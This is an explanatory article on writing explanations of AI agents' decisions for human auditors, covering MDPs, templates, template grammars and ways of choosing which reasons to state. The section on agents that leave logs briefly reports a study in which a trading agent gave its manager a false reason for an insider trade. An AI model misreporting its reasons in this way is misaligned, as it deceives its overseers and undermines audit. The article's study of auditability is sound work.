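# Writing Explanations of AI Agents' Decisions for Human Auditors: Numbers, Words and Tests with Readers

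## The auditor's task and the data behind an explanation

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Examples are a robot that carries parcels through an office building and a program that reads market news and places orders for shares. An auditor is someone who did not build the agent but has to check its decisions, because of an accident, a customer complaint or a rule that requires regular review. Auditors usually read a text that another program has produced from the agent's internal values or logs, rather than working from the raw computation, so a poor text can spoil an otherwise careful audit. Two research fields are relevant to writing this text. Explainable AI looks for ways to make AI systems understandable to people, and natural language generation turns data into prose.

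Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. They have in mind the companies that build the most capable AI systems. An audit of one robot's route is much smaller, but it also involves evidence, a standard, and a judge who did not make the decision. *AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for the continuous auditing of AI systems, adds the idea of an audit question. It defines AI auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions about a system. So nobody can judge an explanation without knowing which question the auditor is using it to answer.

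### What the auditor needs the text for

An auditor may need the explanation to judge a decision against a standard, to find a defect in the agent, or to leave a record that others can check.

To judge a decision, the auditor has to know what information the agent had at the time, which other actions were open to it and how it weighed them. The auditor also needs an outside standard, such as a safety rule or a client's stated priorities. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists regulators and auditors among the people who may demand explanations that demonstrate compliance with ethical, legal and business standards. An explanation written to demonstrate compliance may well leave out evidence against it, but an auditor must be able to conclude from the explanation that the decision was wrong.

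Finding a defect is harder, because the fault may not show in any one decision. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to plant faults in agents that learned by trial and error and test which explanation methods help to repair them. One agent hunts for treasure on a small grid, where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1. Its fault is in the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a future reward once for each step until it is received. With the proper value of 0.99, a large treasure five steps away counts for about 9.5 points. With the faulty value of 0.3, it counts for about 0.02, so the agent takes the small treasure next to it. An explanation that the small treasure scored higher would be true but would not reveal the fault. Another planned fault is a temperature sensor that reads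 5°C too high. In a third case, an agent trained on summer weather runs in winter, though its code contains no error.

For this reason, Rachum and colleagues treat diagnosis as a loop in which the investigator forms a hypothesis, asks again with changed settings and revises the hypothesis. There is some evidence that the right material helps people find flaws. In a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues, cited by Rachum and colleagues, non-experts looked at altered game states for an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. Their rate of identifying the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent. They were looking at pictures, though, and it remains open whether prose would have helped as much.

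Financial auditing also requires a lasting record. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation, requires papers that enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The papers must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusions. If someone later finds a gap in them, an oral explanation may clarify the written record but is not persuasive evidence on its own. The standard governs the auditor's own papers, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is fair because an agent's later account of its own actions has much the same standing as an oral explanation.

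In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) call auditors and investigators "examiners". They say that a system open to examination must either store its explanations along with its decisions or be able to regenerate them later. A regenerated explanation should be identical to the one the system would have given at the time. This can be difficult when the agent keeps learning, because the version that made the decision may no longer exist.

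A person who only wants to act on an agent's advice needs much less explanation than an auditor does. Tomsett and colleagues call such people "executors" and give the example of a driver with a route-planning app. The driver knows whether he prefers the shortest road or a longer and prettier one, and needs just enough explanation to choose. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) set different requirements for end users and accident investigators in *IEEE P7001*, a draft engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. For end users, one level of transparency is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" in displayed or spoken text. For accident investigators, the levels are cumulative. They start with a recording device, then add a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements, then the robot's high-level decisions, and then the reasons for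 those decisions.

The two kinds of reader can even have conflicting needs. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, lists helping users to detect mistakes and building trust as separate purposes of an explanation, and argues that researchers must evaluate an explanation against its purpose. A sentence that makes a receptionist more willing to rely on the delivery robot serves the receptionist, but it is useful to an auditor only if the robot is reliable enough to justify this.

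### What the agent computes

Many planning and learning agents are based on a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives its four components. The states are the situations the agent can be in, such as a robot's location and speed. The actions are what it can do there, such as driving to the next junction. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function assigns a number to every step. Designers who think in terms of losses use costs, which are negative rewards.

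A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. (Some policies assign probabilities to several actions instead.) Since chance plays a part, the same policy can turn out cheap on one day and expensive on another. Its expected cost is the average total over all the ways things could go, with each weighted by its probability. A Q-value answers a narrower question: what total should the agent expect if it takes one particular action now and follows its policy from then on? In terms of cost,

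Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and V(s′) is the expected cost of carrying on from there under the policy. The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that minimises cost takes the action with the lowest Q-value. If the designer has written rewards instead of costs, the signs flip and the agent takes the highest.

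Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, apply this model to a robot that must cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people at work. Each of these concerns is an attribute on which a decision is scored, and the robot minimises a weighted sum of the attributes. In an experiment, they expressed the weights as prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and asked people whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices.

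The following example is invented but follows the same pattern, and its figures are round so that anyone can check the sums. A delivery robot is at a junction and can take either of two routes to its destination.

| Attribute | Route A | Route B | Price | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | $1 a minute | $12 | $7 |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 | 0.5 | $20 a collision | $2 | $10 |
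| Offices passed | 2 | 0 | $0.50 an office | $1 | $0 |
| Total | | | | $15 | $17 |

The robot takes route A. If it has no further choices to make after the junction, $15 and $17 are the Q-values of the two turns, expressed as costs. Route A is worse on two of the three attributes, costing $5 more in time and $1 more in offices, but it costs $8 less in collisions. Its expected 0.1 collisions per trip means an average of ten collisions in a hundred such trips, compared with fifty on route B.

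This table shows how the auditor's jobs differ. Suppose the building's owner thinks hitting a cardboard box should count for only $10. Route A then costs $14 and route B $12, so the robot chose wrongly by the owner's standard, though not by its own. Route B is cheaper whenever a collision is priced below $15. Or suppose the prices are right, but the robot's map still shows clutter that someone cleared away last week, and the true figure for route B is 0.2 expected collisions. Route B would then cost $11. The table would still correctly report what the robot computed, because the error is in the map it used. To leave a record that an auditor can check, the table would also need to include the time of the decision, the version of the map and the source of the prices.

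Explaining even this small choice is harder than explaining a classification. A classifier that sorts parcels by size assigns one label to one image, and an investigator can ask which features of the image led to that label. According to *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), researchers who apply that method to an agent may learn which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For the robot, such a method might identify the clutter ahead, but it would miss the twelve minutes and the two offices, because no sensor can detect them from the junction.

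The number of alternatives also grows quickly. A building with ten successive junctions and two exits from each has 1,024 routes, so somebody has to decide which rejected routes to mention. Each Q-value also depends on what the agent will do later, so a full justification of one turn involves the rest of the policy. Because chance affects results, a collision with a trolley on route A does not show that the robot should have taken route B. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of events or the whole policy. An auditor who is judging one delivery can often rely on an explanation of the action or the sequence, while one who is looking for a defect such as the faulty discount factor needs to examine the policy.

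### From the data to the reader

The structured data about a decision, such as the table with its time and map version, form the decision record. Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists six tasks that many text-producing systems perform: deciding which information to include, ordering it, dividing it among sentences, finding words, choosing expressions that identify the things meant, and forming grammatical sentences. Reiter's older *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* lists three. For an audit, the most important distinction is between content selection, which decides what facts from the decision record go into the explanation, and surface realisation, which turns those facts into sentences, either by fixed patterns or with a language model. Errors can arise at either stage, and also when the auditor reads the explanation.

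The first issue is content selection. "The robot took route A because it has fewer expected collisions" is true and well formed, but it leaves out the five extra minutes and the weight the robot gives each factor. Without these, an auditor cannot tell whether route A was the better choice, even by the robot's own criteria.

Surface realisation can introduce errors even when the content selection is perfect. In the record, route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, a drop from 0.5 to 0.1. A careless phrasing rule might render this as "40 per cent fewer", when the drop is 80 per cent. "Route A avoids collisions" would be worse, since it presents a low risk as no risk.

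A correct sentence can still mislead its reader. "0.5 expected collisions" looks like an even chance of a collision, but if collisions on route B tend to come in pairs, it may mean a one-in-four chance of two. Unfamiliar concepts can also make an explanation hard to understand. Reiter recalls showing a professor of ecology some explanations from a program that classified leaves. The professor struggled with several because they relied on features he did not normally use to tell leaves apart. Tomsett and colleagues call the information a system provides an "explanation" and the understanding someone gains from it an "interpretation", and the professor's difficulty shows why this distinction is useful. If an auditor comes away believing that route A was the safe and obvious choice, we cannot tell from that belief alone whether the fault lay in the selection of information, the wording or the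 reading, and each needs a different fix.

### Agents that leave logs

The robot is a convenient example because one small table holds everything that determined its choice. Most agents now in the news have no such table. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all run on one of three families of language models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Such an agent typically has no price list and computes no total for each option. It leaves a log of instructions, calls to other software, the results of those calls and its own commentary. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that these logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect. Better logging alone does not solve the problem, because reviewers must still reconstruct which actions and checks mattered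 for a particular conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, classes the commentary in the log as a claim for the auditor to test. The commentary is the most tempting part of the log to rely on because it already reads like an explanation. But in one experiment the survey reviews, an agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade. Rerunning the decision isn't a reliable check either, because in another study leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time.

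Ren and colleagues use an invented share order to show what a usable decision record would contain: the news item with its source and time of arrival, the belief that the agent stored because of it, the model version and settings, the stated rationale, the authorisation, the broker's confirmation and the result of a rerun. Only the rationale depends on the agent's own account. They then checked published studies for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's configuration and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months, but a log that meets this requirement can still be an unorganised list of events. Before any program can explain a decision by such an agent, the decision record has to be built from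 the log, often by another language model.

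## Turning a decision record into sentences with templates and grammars

The simplest way to put a decision record into words is a template, a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills from the record. "The robot took [route] because it has [number] fewer expected collisions" is a template with two slots. Researchers have explained MDP decisions this way since at least 2008. Their designs differ mainly in what goes into the slots and how the program chooses between templates.

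### Templates for a single decision

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) uses three templates that fit any MDP. Each one names an action, a situation that carries a reward, and the occupancy frequency, which is the expected number of times the agent will reach that situation if it takes the action and then follows its policy. The plainest template reads "[action] is likely to take you to [situation] about [number] times". The second adds that the frequency is as high (or as low) as for any other action. In the strongest, the action is "the only action that is likely to" lead there, and its frequency is higher (or lower) than any other action's.

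The program picks a template by comparing frequencies. If the chosen action's frequency is at least twice the next highest, the program uses the strongest wording. If the action leads by less, the program writes "as high as any other action", and if it does not lead at all, the program uses the plain version. Designers can adjust this margin and should choose it carefully, because a small change in frequency can change the wording. Suppose the best action has a frequency of 0.86 and the runner-up 0.45. The text then rates the best action only "as high as any other", though the runner-up's frequency is about half as high. If the runner-up drops to 0.42, the text calls the best action the only one likely to succeed.

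The strongest template can also mislead readers about events that an agent wants to avoid. In the two-route example, route A has 0.1 expected collisions and route B has 0.5, so route A is lowest by a wide margin. The filled template would read: "Route A is the only action that is likely to take you to a collision about 0.1 times, which is lower than any other action." A reader who stops halfway will think that route A is the dangerous one.

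An earlier design by Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, had four templates. One applied when only one action was available. The others required the action to have the highest chance of reaching a good situation, or a chance above 50 per cent. An action can have the best expected total without meeting any of these conditions, for instance by leading to several moderately good outcomes, and the program might then have no template to use. The plain template of 2009 makes no comparison, so it always fits.

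All of these templates describe the results of an action. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, also cover what the robot believes and how it came to believe it. Their simulated robot scouts buildings for a human teammate, who must decide whether to put on protective gear before going in. Because the robot cannot observe every danger directly, its model is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent estimates the probability of each state from sensor readings. Wang and colleagues wrote a template for each part of this model.

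| Part of the model | What the program inserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The chosen action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | The probability of a state | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Outcome | The chance of a result, weighted by the beliefs | A 33% chance of injury without protective gear |
| Observation | A sensor reading | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
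| Sensor accuracy | The sensor's error rate | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward | Whether a goal gains or loses | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

Sentences about beliefs and sensors would help an auditor find a fault like the delivery robot's outdated map. A comparison of the two routes would repeat the wrong collision figure, whereas a sentence naming last week's map as the source would show the auditor where to look. The 67 per cent and the 33 per cent in the table appear to be one belief stated in two ways, though a reader could mistake them for separate pieces of evidence. Nothing in the calculation supports the words "a little" in the reward sentence, because the program chooses that sentence only by whether the expected reward is positive or negative. A designer wrote the words in advance, and they would appear even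 if the gear delayed the team by an hour.

A contrastive explanation has to name a particular rejected alternative, and none of these templates does so by itself. Students in the 2009 study often wanted to know why the recommended action was better than the one they preferred. Khan and colleagues therefore extended their system to fill the same templates for the student's preferred action as well, so that the two sets of sentences could be compared. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* puts the comparison into a single template with five slots. They hold what the alternative would improve and by how much, the alternative itself (which the reader sees drawn on a map), what it would worsen and by how much, and then the improvement and the deterioration again without figures. For the delivery robot, the result would be close to this:

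> I could save 5 minutes and pass 2 fewer offices by taking route B instead. However, this would add 0.4 expected collisions. I decided not to do that because the savings in time and offices are not worth the extra collisions.

The wording of a slot depends on the type of attribute. For events such as collisions, the program gives an expected number, and for quantities with a standard unit, such as time, it gives the amount. Intrusiveness has no unit, and a total of 3.5 penalty points would mean nothing to a reader, so the program counts the locations with each grade, as in "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations". If the robot's plan is the best possible on some attribute, the program uses a simpler sentence to say so.

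### A template grammar for the two routes

The fixed words in a template may be grammatical with some slot values but not others. Busemann and Horacek, in *A Flexible Shallow Approach to Text Generation*, quote an instruction from an older system, "Carefully slide [x] out along its guide", which works for "the drawer" but not "the drawers" because "its" is singular. The five-slot template has a similar weakness. Its original wording is "is not worth", and I changed "is" to "are" above.

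A template grammar avoids this by building the sentence from smaller pieces. Busemann's *Best-First Surface Realization* describes TG/2, a system in which each rule has four main parts: the kind of phrase it builds, a test on the input data, a pattern that mixes fixed words with calls to other rules, and constraints that make words agree. The program finds the rules that build the required phrase and whose tests are met, applies one of them, and does the same for every phrase the rule calls for. If a rule fails later, the program goes back and tries another.

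The grammar below works on the same principle. A gain is an attribute on which the chosen route is better than the rejected one, and a loss is an attribute on which it is worse. Words in capitals still need replacing.

| Rule | Builds | Condition | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SENTENCE | Chosen route has the lower total cost, with at least one gain and one loss | The robot took CHOSEN instead of REJECTED because CHOSEN GAINS, although it LOSSES. |
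| 2 | SENTENCE | Chosen route has the lower total cost, with no losses | The robot took CHOSEN instead of REJECTED because CHOSEN GAINS. |
| 3 | SENTENCE | Chosen route has the higher total cost | The robot took CHOSEN although REJECTED had the lower total cost. |
| 4 | GAINS or LOSSES | One attribute | PHRASE |
| 5 | GAINS or LOSSES | Two attributes, larger cost difference first | PHRASE and PHRASE |
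| 6 | PHRASE | Chosen route has the higher value | VERB AMOUNT more NOUN |
| 7 | PHRASE | Chosen route has the lower value | VERB AMOUNT fewer NOUN |

In rules 6 and 7, the noun is singular if the amount is exactly 1 and plural otherwise. The verbs and nouns come from a vocabulary table.

| Field in the record | Verb | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| travel_time | takes | minute | minutes |
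| exp_collisions | has | expected collision | expected collisions |
| offices_passed | passes | office | offices |

The sentence for the robot's decision then develops as follows.

| Step | Text so far |
|---|---|
| Start | SENTENCE |
| Rule 1: $15 is less than $17, with one gain and two losses | The robot took CHOSEN instead of REJECTED because CHOSEN GAINS, although it LOSSES. |
| Insert the route names | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A GAINS, although it LOSSES. |
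| Rule 4: collisions are the only gain | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A PHRASE, although it LOSSES. |
| Rule 7: 0.1 is 0.4 less than 0.5, and 0.4 takes the plural | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it LOSSES. |
| Rule 5: time ($5) comes before offices ($1) | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it PHRASE and PHRASE. |
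| Rule 6: 12 is 5 more than 7 | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes and PHRASE. |
| Rule 6: 2 is 2 more than 0 | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes and passes 2 more offices. |

If route A passed only one office, the constraint would produce "1 more office" without any new template.

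The conditions on total cost matter more to an auditor than the grammar. Suppose a fault sends the robot down route B. Without those conditions, rule 1 would produce "The robot took route B instead of route A because route B takes 5 fewer minutes and passes 2 fewer offices, although it has 0.4 more expected collisions." Every figure is correct, but the robot calculated a lower total cost for route A, so the stated reason is false. With the conditions, rule 3 applies and the auditor reads that the robot took route B although route A had the lower total cost.

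Real grammars of this kind are larger but still manageable. Busemann and Horacek used TG/2 to write air-quality reports from pollution measurements. Their German grammar has 105 rules and their French one 122, and the system covers 384 report structures. Building the application took about eight person-months, including the links to the database, and the French version added little more than a week. They recommend the method for factual reports in a technical field, and advise against it when developers cannot say early on what the texts must cover.

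### Translating an agent's rules into English

A decision record may contain logical rules instead of prices. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, explain the choices of a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them. One of its rules is to leave the shop with as many items as possible, and a stronger rule forbids stealing. The core of the stronger rule is

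G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

where G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and o stands for any object on sale. The program turns it into English in four steps:

1. It reads the rule as applying to every object.
2. It moves the outer "not" to the front, so that the rule now denies that there is any object for which the robot eventually leaves, holds the object and has not bought it.
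3. It arranges the three conditions into a clause. Actions and positive statements come first, so "leave" becomes the main verb, "holding" follows in a "while" phrase, and "not bought" goes into a "which" clause.
4. It replaces the symbol o with "any thing", drops "eventually" because English usually leaves it out, and attaches the "not" to the main verb.

The output is a first-person statement that the robot does not leave the store "while holding any thing which I have not bought". The program can then fit this clause into a larger template, using the past tense for what the robot did and "would" for what it might have done.

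The translation of the weaker rule is less exact. The robot incurs a penalty for each item it fails to bring, but in English the rule is that it must leave with everything. Kasenberg and colleagues accepted this inaccuracy to keep the sentences simple. An auditor could easily conclude that the robot broke an absolute rule when it had only fallen one item short of a target.

To evaluate the system, they recruited 90 people online and obtained usable data from 89. Each participant read five dialogues in one of three versions. The first came from the full system. The second tested the value of the content by using fluent handwritten replies that gave little detail, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." The third tested the wording. It kept the full system's content, but the program translated the formulas almost symbol by symbol, which produced rules such as "always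 not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The full system scored higher than both baselines on the two understanding ratings. On trust, it scored clearly higher than the literal translation (p = .004), but its lead over the low-detail replies fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .060). The type of explanation accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in each understanding rating and about an eighth of the variation in trust. The two baselines did not differ significantly.

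Separate baselines are useful because a single comparison with a poor explanation could not show whether content or wording made the difference. The separation is incomplete because the low-detail replies were also much shorter and lacked the full system's follow-up questions and answers, so length may explain part of the result. Participants also only reported whether they understood, and were not asked to predict what the robot would do in another shop.

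Such a question might have exposed a problem in the full system's output. When asked which rules it broke, the robot replies "I did not leave the store while holding the watch." The robot left the store without the watch, but the sentence can also mean that it stayed inside. Stacked negations are even harder to follow in the literal version, where the robot says in one reply that it could have made a quoted rule "false but that would have broken more important rules".

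### Errors in templated text

Raw variable names are the easiest fault to spot. Khan and colleagues applied their templates to a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, and intended the explanations for caregivers. They changed the variable names to make them friendlier, but one explanation still gives the result of doing nothing as "prompt = NoPrompt about 12.71 times". Another line has a grammatical error in "which is the higher than any other action".

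The figure of 12.71 is correct, but a caregiver could not check it by watching and counting, because the occupancy frequency includes the model's discount factor of 0.95, which makes later steps count for less. A situation that occurred at every one of the model's 100 steps would score only about 19.9. Khan and colleagues recognise that users may need the discount explained.

They also tested explanations from a course-advising system with 37 students, each of whom read three. In 65 of 111 cases, the student said they understood the explanation without further information. 24 of the 37 students found explanations by human advisers easier to understand. The advisers could talk about courses and careers, while the templates could use only the names in the model.

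A vocabulary table fixes much of this. Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep theirs in a separate file so that the same program can be used in another field. In their course adviser, the table turns "act PDPS" into "taking Introduction to Program Design and Problem Solving" and a value of "Good" into "a grade of A or B". The result is readable but repetitive, and one sentence contains "a grade of A or B" three times. Busemann and Horacek use extra rules to prevent such repetition. Their program keeps track of what it has just written, leaves out a date that still applies, and adds "either" when a second threshold comparison has the same negative result as the first.

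Gaps in the rules are harder to find, because they appear only when an unusual record arrives. The two-route grammar has at least two gaps. If the routes cost exactly the same, none of the first three rules applies. If route A is better on all three attributes, rule 2 applies but no rule can build a list of three gains, so the grammar produces no explanation for the decision that is easiest to justify. Dodson and colleagues define "likely" as a probability above 0.5 and "unlikely" as one below 0.5, which leaves no word for a probability of exactly 0.5.

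A default sentence may hide a problem that a missing sentence would reveal. When Dodson and colleagues' program cannot find reasons that favour the recommended action, it states that the action is best because it leads to the greatest expected reward. This keeps the explanation from contradicting the policy, and it is reasonable for a student adviser whose policy is known to be optimal. But using this default in an audit would mean assuming that the policy is optimal, which is what the auditor has to check.

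### What templates guarantee

Templates are useful for an audit mainly because an auditor can trace every clause to a field in the decision record and to the rule that put it there. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, tested this. They had language models write the code for a rule-based text generator, which then ran without any language model. Given 25 of its outputs with one word highlighted in each, two software engineers always found the line of code that had produced the word, taking 9.6 seconds on average. In a separate check of 100 outputs, expert readers found no invented facts but found omissions in 6 per cent. In texts that a language model wrote directly, they found serious inventions in 5 per cent and minor ones in 7 per cent.

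Their result also bears on how much work templates require. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that experts have to redesign hand-made logic templates and variables even after a small change to the task. This is a fair criticism of systems with many specialised rules, but it is weaker if a language model can write the rules and people can inspect them before use. Unforeseen input remains a problem, as some of the generated programs failed when dates arrived in a different format.

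Traceability protects the contents of the slots much better than the fixed words around them. "Because", "only" and "a little" are also claims, and unless a condition checks them, a program will print them even when they are false. A recent system shows how easily this can happen. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains the decisions of a program that schedules nurses under twenty policies. Each violation carries a penalty, such as 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference and more for understaffing a shift.

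A user chooses a question from a form, such as why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program adds a constraint that puts Howard on that shift, computes a new schedule, and looks up which policies it violates. It then gives the prepared sentence for each violated policy as a reason. In Howard's case, the explanation is that all possible schedules with him on the day shift would violate policies, including another nurse's preference for day shifts.

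The program had not established this. The search for the best schedule was too large to finish, so the program stopped after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. Readers learn from a note below the explanation that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that an unexamined schedule might violate none. The words "all possible schedules" are part of the template, so the program prints them whether or not the search finished. The template could have included a condition that printed "the best schedule found in five seconds" when the search was incomplete.

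Templates also cannot guarantee that a reader will understand a true sentence. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) gives the example of a robot that runs memory exercises and ends one early. Its record contains a reason (the user's frustration was 0.8) and a condition under which it would have acted differently (frustration of 0.7 or lower), and each becomes one clear sentence. A caregiver can trace both figures to the record and still not know what a frustration of 0.8 looks like.

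Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people about two of their explanations, including Howard's. For each explanation, nine said it made sense at once. Most of the others had to reread it, and one person said the first explanation, about a nurse's day off, did not make sense. Five wanted more information about Howard's case, and three about the other. With so few people, the true share who would say an explanation made sense at once could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. The survey had no comparison group and no questions with right or wrong answers, so it measured only whether the explanations felt clear. Nobody said Howard's explanation didn't make sense, but readers could not have learned from its text that the search behind "all possible schedules" had stopped after five seconds.

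## How much to include: completeness against readability

The grammar's sentence for the two routes mentions every attribute, which is easy when there are only three. The hand-washing system that Khan and colleagues explained has a model with 207,360 states, and the value of an action depends on how often the system will reach each one. A list of every state would be too long to read, so the program has to omit most of them, and the designer needs a rule for choosing which states to mention.

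*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that each of its statements is true of the system, and complete to the extent that they cover the whole system. "Route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions" is sound but far from complete. Sufficiency is a more modest aim than completeness, because a sufficient explanation only has to show that the chosen action scored best.

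### The fewest facts that justify an action

Khan and colleagues start from the fact that the value of a policy is a sum. For every situation that carries a reward, the program multiplies the occupancy frequency λ by the reward r and adds up the results:

V = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ

Each product is a term. States that earn the same reward can share a term, which reduces the hand-washing model to 19 terms.

If an explanation mentions only some of the terms, the others might be bad, so the method assumes the worst about them. It keeps the frequency of each omitted situation but replaces the reward with the lowest possible one, r_min. The explanation then guarantees a value of

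V_E = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ (terms stated) + Σ λⱼ · r_min (terms left out)

Because these agents maximise reward, the explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than the Q-value of every other action. To find the shortest sufficient explanation, the program calculates the gain from stating each term, λᵢ · (rᵢ − r_min). It then adds the terms one at a time, largest gain first, until the explanation is sufficient.

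Suppose an action has three terms worth 6, 3 and 1, and each would be worth 0 at worst. If the best rival scores 8, the explanation needs the first two terms, because the first guarantees only 6 and the two together guarantee 9. If the rival scores 5, the first term is enough. The number of terms needed also depends on the worst case. If the third term could be worth −2 instead of 0, the first two would guarantee only 7, and the explanation would need all three to show that the action beats the rival at 8.

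The program sorts terms by gain because a term can equal zero and still be the main reason for an action. Suppose an agent earns 0 for a safe trip and −10 for a collision, and its chosen route is safe nine times in ten. The term for safe trips is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Leaving it out would mean counting those trips as collisions, which would make the term 0.9 × −10 = −9, so its gain is 9. Including it guarantees that the route is worth at least −1, which is more than the −5 for a route with an even chance of a collision.

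In practice these explanations are short. Khan and colleagues generated 382 starting states for the hand-washing model, and no explanation needed more than 6 of the 19 terms, while 355 needed 4 or fewer. In their course-advising model, which has four terms, one was enough in 134 of 182 cases. The second-best action scored on average 46 per cent as much as the best in the cases that took one term, compared with 81 per cent in those that took two. Close decisions therefore tend to get longer explanations, which suits an auditor because a small error could reverse them.

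The method can also expose a bad choice. No sufficient explanation exists for an action that is not the best, so if the program has stated every term and still cannot show that the action beats a rival, the agent chose wrongly by its own model. But an auditor cannot repeat the proof from the printed text, because the templates give frequencies without the rewards, the worst cases or the rival's total. The proof also assumes that the model is correct. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that they cannot justify the model's probabilities and rewards. If the delivery robot relied on its outdated map, the program could still produce a sufficient explanation for taking the wrong route.

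Khan and colleagues' student study suggests that people can understand a sufficient explanation and still find it inadequate. Students understood the explanation as it stood in 59 per cent of the 111 responses but wanted more information in 69 per cent, so both must have been true of at least 31 responses. When asked what was missing, students mostly wanted the system to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. A longer explanation from the same model could not have covered these factors, because the model did not include them.

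But a short sentence could have told the students that the system ignored these things. An auditor needs the same kind of sentence, because an outside standard may cover matters that the agent never scored. The delivery robot has no attribute for noise or for blocking a fire door, so an explanation can be sufficient within the robot's model even if the robot blocks a fire door every day.

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 responses, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these. This is encouraging for a course adviser, but an auditor would want to know whether the students were right to change their minds, which the count doesn't show.

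### Reasons for and against

Khan's method gives the reasons for an action but does not set out the reasons against it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, select both. Their agents keep a separate Q-value for each type of reward instead of a single total, so a program can compare two actions one attribute at a time. For the two routes, measured in dollars saved by taking route A, the differences are +8 for collisions, −5 for time and −1 for offices. The selection then takes four steps:

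1. Add up the disadvantages. Time and offices come to 6.
2. Take advantages, largest first, until their sum is greater than this. Collisions alone give 8, so the program selects only collisions.
3. Add up the selected advantages, but leave out the smallest. With only one selected, nothing remains and the sum is 0.
4. Take disadvantages, largest first, until their sum is greater than the figure from step 3. Time alone gives 5, so the program selects only time.

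The last two steps show that every selected advantage is necessary, because without the smallest one the stated disadvantages would outweigh the rest. The explanation no longer mentions the offices and now reads: "The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes."

This rule can make a narrow decision look easy. Whenever one advantage is enough, step 3 gives 0 and step 4 selects exactly one disadvantage, however many there are. Suppose route A saved $8 in collisions but was worse on ten other attributes by $0.70 each. The disadvantages would total $7, but the explanation would mention only one of them, worth $0.70.

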